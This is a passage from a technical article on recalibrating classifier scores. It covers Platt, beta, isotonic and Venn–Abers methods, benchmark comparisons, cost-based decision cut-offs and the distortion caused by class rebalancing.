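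A common remedy is to replace 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme numbers, but the choice of numbers is arbitrary. A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested adding two imaginary cases, a positive one below all the real scores and a negative one above them. In the example, the lowest two values would rise from 0 to 1/3 and the highest three would fall from 1 to 3/4. The correction gets smaller as the blocks at the ends get larger.

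Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data than Platt scaling, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found with boosted trees.

### Beta calibration

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, looked for a method that needs little data, like Platt scaling, but suits scores between 0 and 1. Instead of bell curves, which extend beyond that range, they assume that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution. Dividing one beta distribution by the other leads to the map

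log-odds of the new probability = a × log(s) − b × log(1 − s) + c.

The three parameters come from a logistic regression with log(s) and −log(1 − s) as its features. The method requires a and b to be non-negative so that the calibrated probability never decreases as s increases.

If a = b, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. Different values of a and b allow different corrections for scores near 0 and scores near 1. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01, while 0.99 falls to 0.91. This would suit a classifier that is overconfident only in its positive predictions.

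With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the right-hand side is log(s / (1 − s)), so every score stays the same. Beta calibration can therefore leave scores unchanged when they need no correction. Kull and colleagues show this with a naive Bayes classifier whose scores on a vowel data set were already quite well calibrated. The fitted beta calibration map was close to the identity, whereas Platt scaling applied to the scores made both the log-loss and the Brier score worse. The fitted parameters still vary by chance, so beta calibration may slightly distort correct scores if the calibration set is small.

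Kull and colleagues present the ability to leave scores unchanged as an advantage over Platt scaling. This is an advantage only when Platt scaling is applied directly to the scores, because Platt scaling applied to their log-odds can also leave them unchanged.

### Venn–Abers predictors

Isotonic regression does not show how much its output depends on a few calibration cases. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, address this by running it twice for each new case, adding the case to the data with the label 0 in the first run and the label 1 in the second. The two runs give the new case a pair of probabilities, p₀ and p₁.

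The table shows the result for three possible new cases with the ten calibration cases from the previous example.

| Position of the new case | Ordinary isotonic regression | p₀ | p₁ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Between cases 5 and 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Above case 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 |

Users who need a single number can combine the pair with the formula p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). This number minimises the worst-case increase in log-loss over whichever of the two probabilities was computed with the correct label, and it is never exactly 0 or 1.

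Vovk and Petej prove that the value from the run with the correct label is perfectly calibrated, whatever the classifier or the shape of the population. That value is p₁ if the new case is positive and p₀ if it is negative. The proof uses the fact that each value in isotonic regression is the share of positives in its block. If the new case is equally likely to be any of the cases in a block that is three quarters positive, it is positive with probability 3/4.

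This argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also bases the guarantee on exchangeability. Exchangeability can fail if the population changes over time or if the calibration set contains many related measurements. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which predicts when drivers will change lanes, treats the gap between p₀ and p₁ as a useful indication of uncertainty even though the guarantee does not strictly apply there.

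The guarantee also covers only one of the two values, and nobody knows which one until the outcome is known. It does not cover the number made by combining them. Probabilities can meet the guarantee without being informative. Vovk and Petej mention a predictor that meets it while ignoring all the features and giving every case the pair k / (n + 1) and (k + 1) / (n + 1), where k of the n earlier cases were positive.

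According to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the two values in the pair converge as the sample grows. Cases with the same score can still have very different true probabilities, even when the gap between the two values is narrow, so the pair is not a confidence interval for the true conditional probability of an individual case.

In the 2012 version, the classifier itself also learns from the new case, once with each label. This shows how sensitive the classifier is, but it requires training it twice for every prediction. A fully grown tree would isolate the new case under either label, so the pair of probabilities would be 0 and 1, which is uninformative. The 2015 version trains the classifier once and uses a separate calibration set. After sorting the calibration scores and some preparation, it needs only a quick search for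 each new case. A further version repeats this with cross-validation and combines the pairs.

### Different maps for different regions

All these methods give the same probability to every case with the same score. Leathart and colleagues instead learn a probability calibration tree, which sorts cases by their original features and applies a separate version of Platt scaling in each leaf. If the classifier is overconfident about young patients and underconfident about old ones, the tree can split on age and correct each group differently.

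The algorithm grows the tree with C4.5 and does not split nodes with fewer than 15 cases. The map in each node starts from the one in the node above, so the maps in small nodes are not fitted from their own cases alone. The algorithm then prunes the tree according to the squared error of the probabilities rather than the number of wrong labels. If no split helps, only the top node remains, and the result is ordinary Platt scaling.

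In one example, a support vector machine gives a case a score of 2.389. The tree turns this score into a probability of 0.92, 0.09 or 0.97, depending on two yes-or-no features. In the leaf with 0.09, higher scores lead to lower probabilities. The method can therefore change the order of cases, which a single increasing function cannot do.

Leathart and colleagues also consider a classifier that gives every case the base rate. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot improve it, but a probability calibration tree turns it into something close to an ordinary decision tree. With this added flexibility, small leaves can again reflect chance patterns, because the algorithm uses the same labels to choose its splits and fit its calibration maps. Cross-validation during pruning reduces this risk but does not remove it.

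### What a map from scores cannot repair

A map that uses only the score gives cases with the same score the same probability, so it cannot remove grouping loss. Berta and colleagues make the more general point that recalibration can reduce the calibration loss but never the rest of the expected Brier score or log-loss. It can increase the rest by merging different scores.

A calibration map that never decreases also cannot correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.3 to a group in which 60 percent are positive and 0.6 to an equally large group in which 40 percent are. Isotonic regression gives both groups 0.5, which is calibrated but no longer distinguishes them. Histogram binning with a boundary between the two scores would give them 0.6 and 0.4, the correct values, because it does not require probabilities to rise with the score. With small bins, however, it may also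 reverse groups that the classifier ranked correctly.

### Re-estimating the leaves of a tree or the rules of a list

Calibrating a small decision tree or rule list requires no assumption about the shape of the map from scores to probabilities. As in honest estimation, one can replace each leaf frequency with the share of positives among the fresh labelled cases that reach it. Kull and colleagues warn that estimating a separate frequency for each score overfits badly when almost every case has its own score, but this is not a problem with ten leaves and thousands of fresh cases.

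Estimating a probability for each leaf or rule is better than estimating one for each score, because leaves or rules with the same score can have different true frequencies. Separate estimates can also improve the ranking.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin of error for each new frequency. With n fresh cases in a leaf, the frequency is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

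of the leaf's true frequency with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 200 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69 / 400) = 0.096. A leaf with 60 positives among 200 fresh cases therefore has a frequency of 0.30, and its true frequency probably lies between about 0.20 and 0.40. If the margins are to hold for all L leaves at once with the same probability, 2L replaces 2 in the formula.

| Fresh cases in the leaf | 95% margin for one leaf | 95% margin for ten leaves at once |
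|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the frequency, which makes it too cautious for rare classes. If none of 200 fresh cases is positive, the inequality gives an upper limit of 0.096 for the true frequency. But if the true frequency were just 0.02, the chance of seeing no positives would be only 1.8 percent. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a much narrower range in such cases.

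Small leaves are the main obstacle. With only ten fresh cases in a leaf, the margin is 0.43, and the new frequency may well be worse than a smoothed version of the old one. Platt scaling and beta calibration use all the fresh cases to fit two or three parameters, so they are less noisy for trees with many small leaves, but they assume that leaves with similar scores need similar corrections.

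## How much does recalibration improve scores in large comparisons?

How much a calibration map can improve scores depends on how distorted they were, which differs between learners. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learners on eight two-class problems with base rates from 3 to 53 percent. They trained many versions of each learner on 4,000 cases, including ten styles of decision tree and neural networks of many sizes. They then fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 1,000 other cases.

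| Learner | Scores before recalibration | Effect of recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, boosted stumps, support vector machines | too close to the middle | large improvement |
| Naive Bayes | too close to 0 and 1 | large improvement, more with isotonic regression |
| Random forests | slightly too close to the middle on five of eight problems | improvement if the calibration set is large enough |
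| Bagged trees, logistic regression | well calibrated | little or none |
| Neural networks | well calibrated | slightly worse |
| Single decision trees | erratic because of high variance | some improvement with isotonic regression |
| Nearest neighbours | no general pattern reported | improvement if the calibration set is large enough |

Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before recalibration, while boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best ones afterwards. Recalibration barely improves how a classifier ranks cases, so boosted trees must have ranked them well from the start. Single trees and naive Bayes were still among the weaker learners after recalibration.

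Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases for every learner except single trees. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, while isotonic regression was at least as good with 1,000 or more. A small calibration set made the probabilities worse for learners that were already well calibrated.

They reasoned that single trees must be well calibrated "on average", because averaging many of them gives well-calibrated scores, but any one tree may still be poorly calibrated.

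### Default classifiers on 30 tasks

In January 2026, Manokhin and Grønhaug published a comparison of 21 classifiers with default settings. They used 30 two-class tasks from TabArena, a curated collection of real tabular datasets with 500 to 250,000 cases each. The table shows the average relative change after recalibration and how often each method helped.

| Method | Mean change in log-loss | Runs with lower log-loss | Mean change in Brier score | Runs with lower Brier score |
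|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | smaller fall | – |
| Isotonic regression | slight rise | – | −3.7% | 52.5% |

Pearsonify, a recent method for putting intervals around probabilities, made log-loss much worse.

Platt scaling lowered log-loss by almost 10 percent on average but helped in only half of the runs. The average therefore reflects large gains in a minority of runs whose scores were very poor. For example, if log-loss falls by 75 percent in one run, from 2.0 to 0.5, and rises by 1 percent in three others, the mean change is a fall of 18 percent.

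Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and a simple neural network tended to have a higher log-loss than a predictor that gives every case the base rate. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 may only partly explain this for nearest neighbours. Manokhin and Grønhaug coded categories as whole numbers and did no other model-specific preparation, such as rescaling the features. The poor result for nearest neighbours may therefore be due more to unscaled features than to the method itself.

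Recalibration seldom helped the strongest classifiers. CatBoost (a program for boosted trees), the explainable boosting machine (a related method) and TabICL (a neural network pre-trained on other tables) each had a better average rank for log-loss without recalibration than with any of the recalibration methods. TabPFN, another pre-trained network, improved with beta calibration. The study did not test whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

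### Post-hoc improvement in CalArena

*CalArena*, which Berta and colleagues published in May 2026, is larger still. Its name for recalibration is "post-hoc calibration", because it takes place after training. The main measure is post-hoc improvement:

improvement = mean loss of the original scores − mean loss of the recalibrated scores.

The improvement from recalibration is the mean loss before it minus the mean loss after it, measured on the same test cases. The loss is a proper scoring rule, usually the Brier score. A positive value means that recalibration helped. Any expected improvement must come from a lower calibration loss, and the value falls if the recalibration map merges scores with different true probabilities.

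In the earlier example, the tree with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.19. Mapping its scores to the correct leaf frequencies, 0.75 and 0.25, improves the Brier score by 0.0025, while mapping both to the base rate of 0.5 worsens it by 0.06. Both maps produce perfectly calibrated scores, so both have an ECE of zero.

Berta and colleagues describe their benchmark as nearly 2,000 experiments, and the ones they list add up to 1,791. Each experiment pairs one classifier with one data set. Among the two-class experiments, 832 use classical models for data tables (such as logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost), 314 use more advanced models for tables, and 13 use image classifiers. The remaining 632 experiments have three or more classes. The benchmark uses stored predictions from classifiers that other researchers had trained, and fits 19 maps to the two-class predictions.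 The table gives the average improvement for nine of these maps. Spline calibration, which does not appear in the earlier comparisons, fits a smooth curve with a penalty for bending.

| Method | Brier score, classical models | Brier score, advanced models | Brier score, image models | Log-loss, classical models | ECE, classical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
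| Spline calibration | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.0030 | 0.0021 | 0.026 | −0.162 | 0.011 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.030 | −0.162 | 0.018 |
| Platt scaling on scores | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
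| Bins with equal numbers of cases | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.026 | −0.125 | 0.024 |

For the classical models, the best average improvement in Brier score is only 0.0036, with a 95 percent margin of 0.0039, so it is not clearly different from zero. The gains for image classifiers are about ten times as large. Taking the square root puts these numbers on the scale of probabilities. If a recalibration map removes all of the calibration loss and adds no other error, an improvement of 0.0036 means that the original scores had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.06, and an improvement of 0.035 means an error of 0.19.

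Berta and colleagues also count how often each method beats the others, including the uncorrected scores in the comparison. For the classical models, the best methods won about 60 percent of these comparisons and the uncorrected scores won about half. For the advanced models, quadratic scaling, spline calibration and beta calibration each won more than 70 percent.

Smooth calibration maps did better than binning and ordinary isotonic regression on tabular data. For the classical models, bins with equal numbers of cases reduced ECE more than any other method but had the worst Brier score. Binning reduces the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, which ECE measures, but it gives the same probability to cases that the classifier had separated. Centred isotonic regression, which has fewer flat steps, had better Brier scores on tabular data than the ordinary version,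 but it did not fix the log-loss because its curve can still reach 0 and 1 at the ends.

Flexible maps can do well if they are constrained. Berta and colleagues used CatBoost itself as a map from scores to probabilities. Limiting its trees to three levels of questions improved it, as did requiring that the probability never fall as the score rose, and doing both worked best.

### Why the studies disagree about Venn–Abers

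Manokhin and Grønhaug rank Venn–Abers first for average reductions in both log-loss and Brier score. In *CalArena*, it ranks only ninth by Brier score on two-class tabular problems, with both classical and advanced models. The data sets are unlikely to explain the difference, because *CalArena*'s experiments with advanced models also use 30 two-class tasks from TabArena.

The results depend partly on the choice of measure. Unlike isotonic regression, Venn–Abers never gives a combined probability of exactly 0 or 1. For the classical models in *CalArena*, it improves the Brier score by only 0.0005 more than isotonic regression does, but it improves log-loss by 0.178 more. It ranks fourth by log-loss instead of ninth. The results also depend on how they are summarised. A mean percentage change gives a lot of weight to a few large gains, while a count of wins ignores the size of the gains. Manokhin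 and Grønhaug found that beta calibration lowered log-loss more often than Venn–Abers, but Venn–Abers had fewer extreme failures and a slightly higher number of extreme successes.

The base models probably matter more, since Venn–Abers also came first by Brier score in the comparison of default classifiers. That comparison included naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and other classifiers with badly distorted scores, whereas the advanced models in *CalArena* were all strong performers on TabArena. A flexible map can correct a large distortion of almost any rising shape, but if the scores are already nearly right, it has little to correct and adds noise. This would also explain why Venn–Abers ranked first by both Brier score and log-loss for the image classifiers in *CalArena*, whose scores needed the largest corrections.

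Tuning also leaves less for recalibration to correct. Berta and colleagues used the settings with the best AUC on validation data for each two-class problem, whereas Manokhin and Grønhaug used default settings. Choosing by AUC does not directly reward calibration, but it can avoid settings that overfit, and overfitting often makes scores too extreme. Shaker and Hüllermeier likewise found that recalibration added little to a tuned random forest. Neither of the 2026 studies varied only the tuning, so its separate effect is unknown.

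The two studies agree more than their rankings suggest. Beta calibration is close to the top in both, and isotonic regression improves the average Brier score but worsens the average log-loss. Platt scaling looks weak in the comparison of default classifiers, but this may be due to the version used, which Manokhin and Grønhaug describe as a sigmoid fitted to the raw scores. In *CalArena*, that version improved the Brier score of the advanced models by 0.0005, compared with 0.0025 for the version that uses log-odds.

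### The cost of holding out calibration data

The studies also count the cost of calibration data differently. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set out of the training data, so the recalibrated classifier had learned from fewer cases than the uncorrected one. Their results therefore measure a net gain:

net gain = post-hoc improvement − increase in loss from training on fewer cases.

Suppose a classifier has a log-loss of 0.300 when trained on all the data, and 0.310 when part of the data is held out for recalibration. If recalibration then lowers the log-loss to 0.296, the post-hoc improvement is 0.014, but the net gain over training on all the data is only 0.004. If recalibration had lowered the log-loss only to 0.305, it would still have helped, but training on all the data would have been better.

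Holding out data for recalibration leaves less for training, which could be why CatBoost seldom gained. Manokhin and Grønhaug say they cannot tell whether a change comes from the calibration map or from the smaller training set. Separating the two effects would require also testing the classifier trained on less data without recalibrating it. The smaller training set does not explain why Venn–Abers ranked above beta calibration, because both methods reduced the training data.

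Beta calibration normally keeps cases in the same order, so any change in AUC should come mainly from the smaller training set. The AUC fell in more runs than it rose, but it increased slightly on average, by 0.06 percent. Training on less data therefore seems to have done little harm to the ranking on average, although it may have affected the probabilities more.

*CalArena* does not measure the effect of holding cases back from training, because it applies every map to the same trained classifier. This is the right comparison for someone who already has a classifier and some unused labelled cases. It also suits someone who needs validation cases anyway to choose settings. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana make this argument for their own design, which used the same 1,000 cases to choose the best version of each learner and to fit the map. But a user who would otherwise have trained a classifier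 with fixed settings on all 5,000 cases loses 1,000 training cases.

Holding out cases for calibration is likely to do the most harm when data are scarce. Five-fold cross-validation on a table with 500 cases leaves 400 for training. If a fifth of these go to calibration, 320 remain to train the classifier and 80 are used to fit the calibration map. With 100,000 cases, 2,000 are more than enough to fit a map with two or three parameters, and they make up only 2 percent of the data. For small data sets, fitting the map to cross-validation or out-of-bag scores can reduce the harm.

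Recalibration can also increase the processor time needed for predictions. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, Venn–Abers raised it by 140 percent on average and Platt scaling by 47 percent, while beta calibration left it almost unchanged.

### Nearest neighbours, single trees and rule lists

None of these comparisons includes rule lists. The 2005 study covers nearest neighbours and single trees, but it shows their errors only in charts. Manokhin and Grønhaug include nearest neighbours but no single trees, and *CalArena* includes neither. Both 2026 studies test ModernNCA, a neural-network version of nearest neighbours, but its scores are not simply the share of k neighbours in each class.

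One other large comparison includes both methods. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, tested six recalibration methods with 11 classifiers on 21 data sets, each with 3 to 15 classes. Their own method, Dirichlet calibration, extends beta calibration to more than two classes. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

| Method | Nearest neighbours, log-loss | Nearest neighbours, Brier score | Single trees, log-loss | Single trees, Brier score |
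|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Bins of equal width | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Bins with equal numbers of cases | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Beta calibration | 4.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| No recalibration | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

For nearest neighbours, isotonic regression gave the best log-loss and Brier score. For single trees, it gave the best log-loss, but leaving the scores uncorrected gave a better Brier score than almost every recalibration method. The two measures probably disagree because single trees often give probabilities of exactly 0, which log-loss penalises far more heavily than the Brier score does.

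The result for trees may also depend on Kull and colleagues' experimental setup. They trained each classifier on three different parts of the training data and averaged the three predictions, apparently for the uncorrected scores too. Each "single tree" was therefore an ensemble of three trees, and recalibrating the members of an ensemble before averaging can make the final scores too moderate.

Suppose two classes are equally common and each of three trees is right for 80 percent of the cases in each class, with independent errors. If all three give a case a score of 1, its true probability of being positive is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.985. The average without recalibration is 1, which is almost right. Recalibrating each tree before averaging changes each score to 0.8, so the average is also 0.8, which is too low. The poor Brier scores after recalibration may therefore not apply to a tree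 used on its own.

Kull and colleagues also report only ranks for these two learners, which do not show how large the gains were. For rule lists, the closest evidence is Obregon's test on only six data sets.

*CalArena* found that smooth maps beat binning. This result may not hold for small trees and rule lists, because each leaf or rule can be given its own new frequency without merging different scores.

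The improvement from post-hoc recalibration is easy to calculate for a particular tree or rule list, given enough test cases. If the scores are off by 0.06 and the true probabilities are near 0.5, a perfect correction improves the Brier score by 0.0036 on average. The improvement for a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it takes about 1,100 test cases for the average improvement to be twice its standard error.

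## When do uncalibrated scores lead to wrong decisions?

*CalArena* found a best average gain in Brier score of 0.0036 for classical models. That gain may make no difference or a large one, depending on how people use the scores.

### The rule for acting

Suppose an action costs c and brings a benefit b if the case turns out positive. If the probability of that is p, the expected benefit is p × b, so one should act when

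p × b > c, or equivalently p > c / b.

If each letter costs a charity $0.68 and a person's gift would be $20, the charity should write to that person if the chance of a gift is above 3.4 percent.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats the general case, where each combination of action and outcome has its own cost. For each outcome, only the difference between acting and not acting matters. Let G be the gain from acting on a positive case and L the loss from acting on a negative one. Acting is better on average when pG > (1 − p)L, which gives the cut-off

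t = L / (L + G).

For the $20 donor, G is $19.32 and L is $0.68, so the cut-off is again 0.034. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is right only if G and L are equal.

Elkan's example of costs that vary by case is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent. For a $1,000 payment, refusing rather than approving gains $1,020 (G) if the payment is fraudulent and loses $40 (L) if it is legitimate, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8 percent. For a $20 payment, the cut-off is 34 percent. With a 5 percent chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the large payment, although it is probably legitimate, and approve the small one.

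Costs are easy to write down inconsistently. Elkan criticises a cost table published with a German credit data set. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 5 to lending to a bad one. This mixes a missed profit with a real loss, so the table gives wrong totals. The cut-off is still right, because under both the published and the corrected costs the bank should refuse a loan if the chance of default is above 1/6.

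### What different uses require

Miscalibration does harm only if it moves a case to the wrong side of the cut-off. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show that the expected loss for such a case is

(G + L) × |f − t|,

where f is the frequency of positives among cases with the same score. Suppose an action costs $2 and brings $10 if the case is positive, so that t is 0.2. If 15 percent of cases with a score of 0.3 are positive, acting on them loses $10 × 0.05 = $0.50 per case. If half of the cases with a score of 0.9 are positive, the score is much further off, but acting is still right and nothing is lost.

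Changing the cut-off can correct for the distortion. If f never falls as the score rises, the cut-off can be set at the score where f reaches t. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that acting on every case above that score gives the same expected result as recalibrating the scores and using t as the cut-off. Elkan recommends finding such a cut-off by experiment for naive Bayes. Finding it this way requires labelled cases, as recalibration does, and a new cut-off is needed whenever the costs change.

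| Use of the scores | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing the 100 cases most likely to be positive | good ranking |
| Applying one cut-off tuned on fresh labelled cases | good ranking |
| Applying one cut-off calculated from costs, or a fixed risk threshold | calibration near the cut-off |
| Deciding when costs or benefits vary by case | calibration over the whole range of cut-offs |
| Estimating the total number of positives | a correct average score |
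| Combining the scores of several models | scores on the same scale |

A charity choosing the top 100 prospective donors needs only to rank them by probability of giving if all donations are worth the same. Suppose instead that one person has a 4 percent chance of giving $50 and another has a 10 percent chance of giving $15. The first is worth more on average, $2.00 against $1.50. Squaring the probabilities preserves their ranking but changes these values to $0.08 and $0.15, so the charity would choose the wrong person.

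Squared scores also give wrong totals. For the 400 patients in the first example, the scores add up to 120 expected cases instead of 200. If one hospital uses squared scores and another uses true probabilities, a joint waiting list would put a patient from the first with a true risk of 0.6 (score 0.36) behind a patient from the second with a risk of 0.4.

Neither recalibration nor a better cut-off removes the loss from grouping different cases under one score. Suppose a calibrated score of 0.3 covers equal numbers of cases with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.2, the best decision from the score alone is to act on all of them. This loses $1 on each case with a true probability of 0.1, or $0.50 per case on average. If the true probabilities were 0.25 and 0.35, there would be no loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues calculate when some loss is certain. For a score of 0.3 and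 a cut-off of 0.2, it is certain when the variance of the true probabilities exceeds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

### The charity mailing experiment

The charity records that Zadrozny and Elkan used come from the data-mining contest at the 1998 KDD conference. They knew of no other public data set with real costs that differ from case to case. The training data cover 95,412 past donors, 4,843 of whom gave again, and the test data cover another 96,367. A letter cost $0.68, so the rule was to write to a person if

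P(donation) × expected amount > $0.68.

The cut-off is 0.136 for someone expected to give $5, 0.068 for $10 and 0.034 for $20. Zadrozny and Elkan estimated the amounts by linear regression and used the same estimates with every method, so differences in profit come from the probabilities alone. The table gives results for most of their methods. The Brier scores in their paper (about 0.095 to 0.102 for the tree-based methods) are twice as large as those in the table because they sum the errors for both classes.

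| Source of the probabilities | Brier score, test | Profit, training | Profit, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtailment with m-estimate | 0.0476 | $17,081 | $14,741 |
| Naive Bayes, ten bins | 0.0476 | $14,897 | $14,642 |
| Curtailment, 100 bagged trees | 0.0476 | $22,109 | $14,502 |
| Curtailment | 0.0477 | $16,823 | $14,190 |
| m-estimate | 0.0478 | $19,248 | $13,897 |
| Laplace estimate | 0.0505 | $21,240 | $12,601 |
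| Base rate for everyone | 0.0480 | $11,923 | $12,252 |
| Score of 1 for everyone | 0.949 | $10,790 | $10,560 |
| Raw leaf frequencies, no pruning | 0.0511 | $24,212 | $10,538 |
| Laplace estimate, 100 bagged trees | 0.0491 | $48,639 | $10,190 |
| Naive Bayes, raw scores | 0.0506 | $10,083 | $9,531 |
| Score of 0 for everyone | 0.0506 | $0 | $0 |

Choosing whom to mail by the raw leaf frequencies earned the charity $22 less than mailing everyone. The tree had found real differences between donors, but its extreme scores led to enough bad decisions to cancel the benefit. Correcting the same kind of tree with curtailment and the m-estimate raised the profit by 40 percent. The corrected profit was higher than the contest winner's and well above the contest's median of $10,720.

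The base rate earned $12,252 although it gives everyone the same probability of donating. Because that probability is calibrated, the rule selected people whose expected gift was above about $13.40, for whom a 5 percent chance of donating covers the cost of the letter. Choosing whom to mail by the leaf frequency of C4.5's pruned tree would have earned the same amount, while choosing by the tree's label would have earned nothing.

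The naive Bayes results are the clearest evidence that calibration itself increased profit. Histogram binning with ten bins raised the profit from $9,531 to $14,642. Binning created ties but otherwise kept the scores in the same order, so better ranking cannot explain the gain.

The Brier scores hardly reflect these differences. The Brier score fell by only 7 percent from raw leaf frequencies to the best single tree. Most of the score is irreducible noise. If a person's true probability of giving is 0.06, an estimate of 0.04 adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but the charity would wrongly skip that person if the expected gift were between $11.33 and $17. The base rate even has a better Brier score than the Laplace estimate, although the Laplace estimate earned $349 more.

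Profits on the training data were a poor guide to profits on the test data. Bagged trees with the Laplace estimate earned $48,639 on the training data but only $10,190 on the test data.

The experiment used only one split into training and test data, so the $99 difference in profit between the top two methods may be due to chance. On CoIL, another contest data set with a rare positive class, the Brier score was 0.0571 for raw leaf frequencies, 0.0560 for the base rate and 0.0542 for curtailment. These scores support the ranking of the methods, but CoIL doesn't include costs, so Zadrozny and Elkan could not repeat the comparison of profits.

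### How rebalancing the classes distorts scores

When positives are rare, most cases have a true probability below 0.5, so a classifier with the usual 0.5 cut-off will label almost everything negative. Many people respond by changing the training data until both classes are equally common. Undersampling discards negative cases, oversampling repeats positive ones, and SMOTE creates artificial positives at random points on the lines between a positive case and its nearest positive neighbours. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) counts 3,097 publications that propose SMOTE variants or related methods.

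Rebalancing the training data can change the cut-off. Elkan proves that if a learner uses a cut-off of 0.5 and the costs require a cut-off of t, one should multiply the number of negative cases by t / (1 − t). For a cut-off of 0.1, this means keeping one negative case in nine. But Elkan advises against rebalancing for decision trees, because the class balance has little effect on which questions the learner picks. With the impurity function 2√(p(1 − p)), it has no effect. It is simpler to train on the original data and change the cut-off directly.

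Rebalancing also raises the scores. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Discarding negatives until a share β remains divides the number of negatives in every group by 1/β, so it multiplies the odds of a positive by 1/β. If 5 percent of the population is positive and the training data are half positive, β is 5/95 and the odds are 19 times too high. To correct a score s, one multiplies its odds by β:

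p = βs / (βs + 1 − s).

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, and dividing by 19 gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of 0.17. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.05, and a case needs a score of 0.95 to be as likely positive as negative. The correction keeps cases in the same order. It assumes that the scores were calibrated for the rebalanced data, and that rebalancing changed the proportions of the classes but not the mix of cases within each class.

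The first assumption often fails for trees. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) predicted wildfires caused by people in part of Alberta. Each case was a square of 10 by 10 kilometres on one day, and only 0.06 percent of the training cases had a fire. They trained random forests of 500 fully grown trees on all the cases with a fire and 1 to 10 percent of those without one (the negatives), then applied the correction. The highest predicted number of fires was more than 40 percent above the lowest, although neither the share of negatives kept nor the number of features considered at each node should have affected the prediction. When they kept only 0.1 percent of the negatives, some forests predicted more than twice the real number of fires.

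Correcting scores for undersampling of the negatives magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation that kept 3 percent of the negatives, the highest score was 0.984 in one forest and 0.952 in another. The correction lowered these to 0.649 and 0.373. The forests' average scores were almost the same before correction but differed by 4.9 percent afterwards.

Another cause may be bias in the trees themselves. In the same simulated setting, single fully grown trees overestimated the number of rare positives by up to 23 percent, even without rebalancing. This contradicts the common view that trees neglect the rare class. The bias depends on the data, and was below 4 percent when the features had bell-shaped distributions. Phelps and colleagues recommend a calibration map learned from data, such as beta calibration, but did not test one here.

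SMOTE breaks the second assumption because its artificial cases change the mix of positive cases. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared the methods on five data sets using random forests and boosted trees.

| Training data | Mean ECE | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Original, with more weight on the rare class | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
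| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

For boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the odds correction raised ECE slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.026. Liu recommends recalibrating after any resampling. However, Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the study does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

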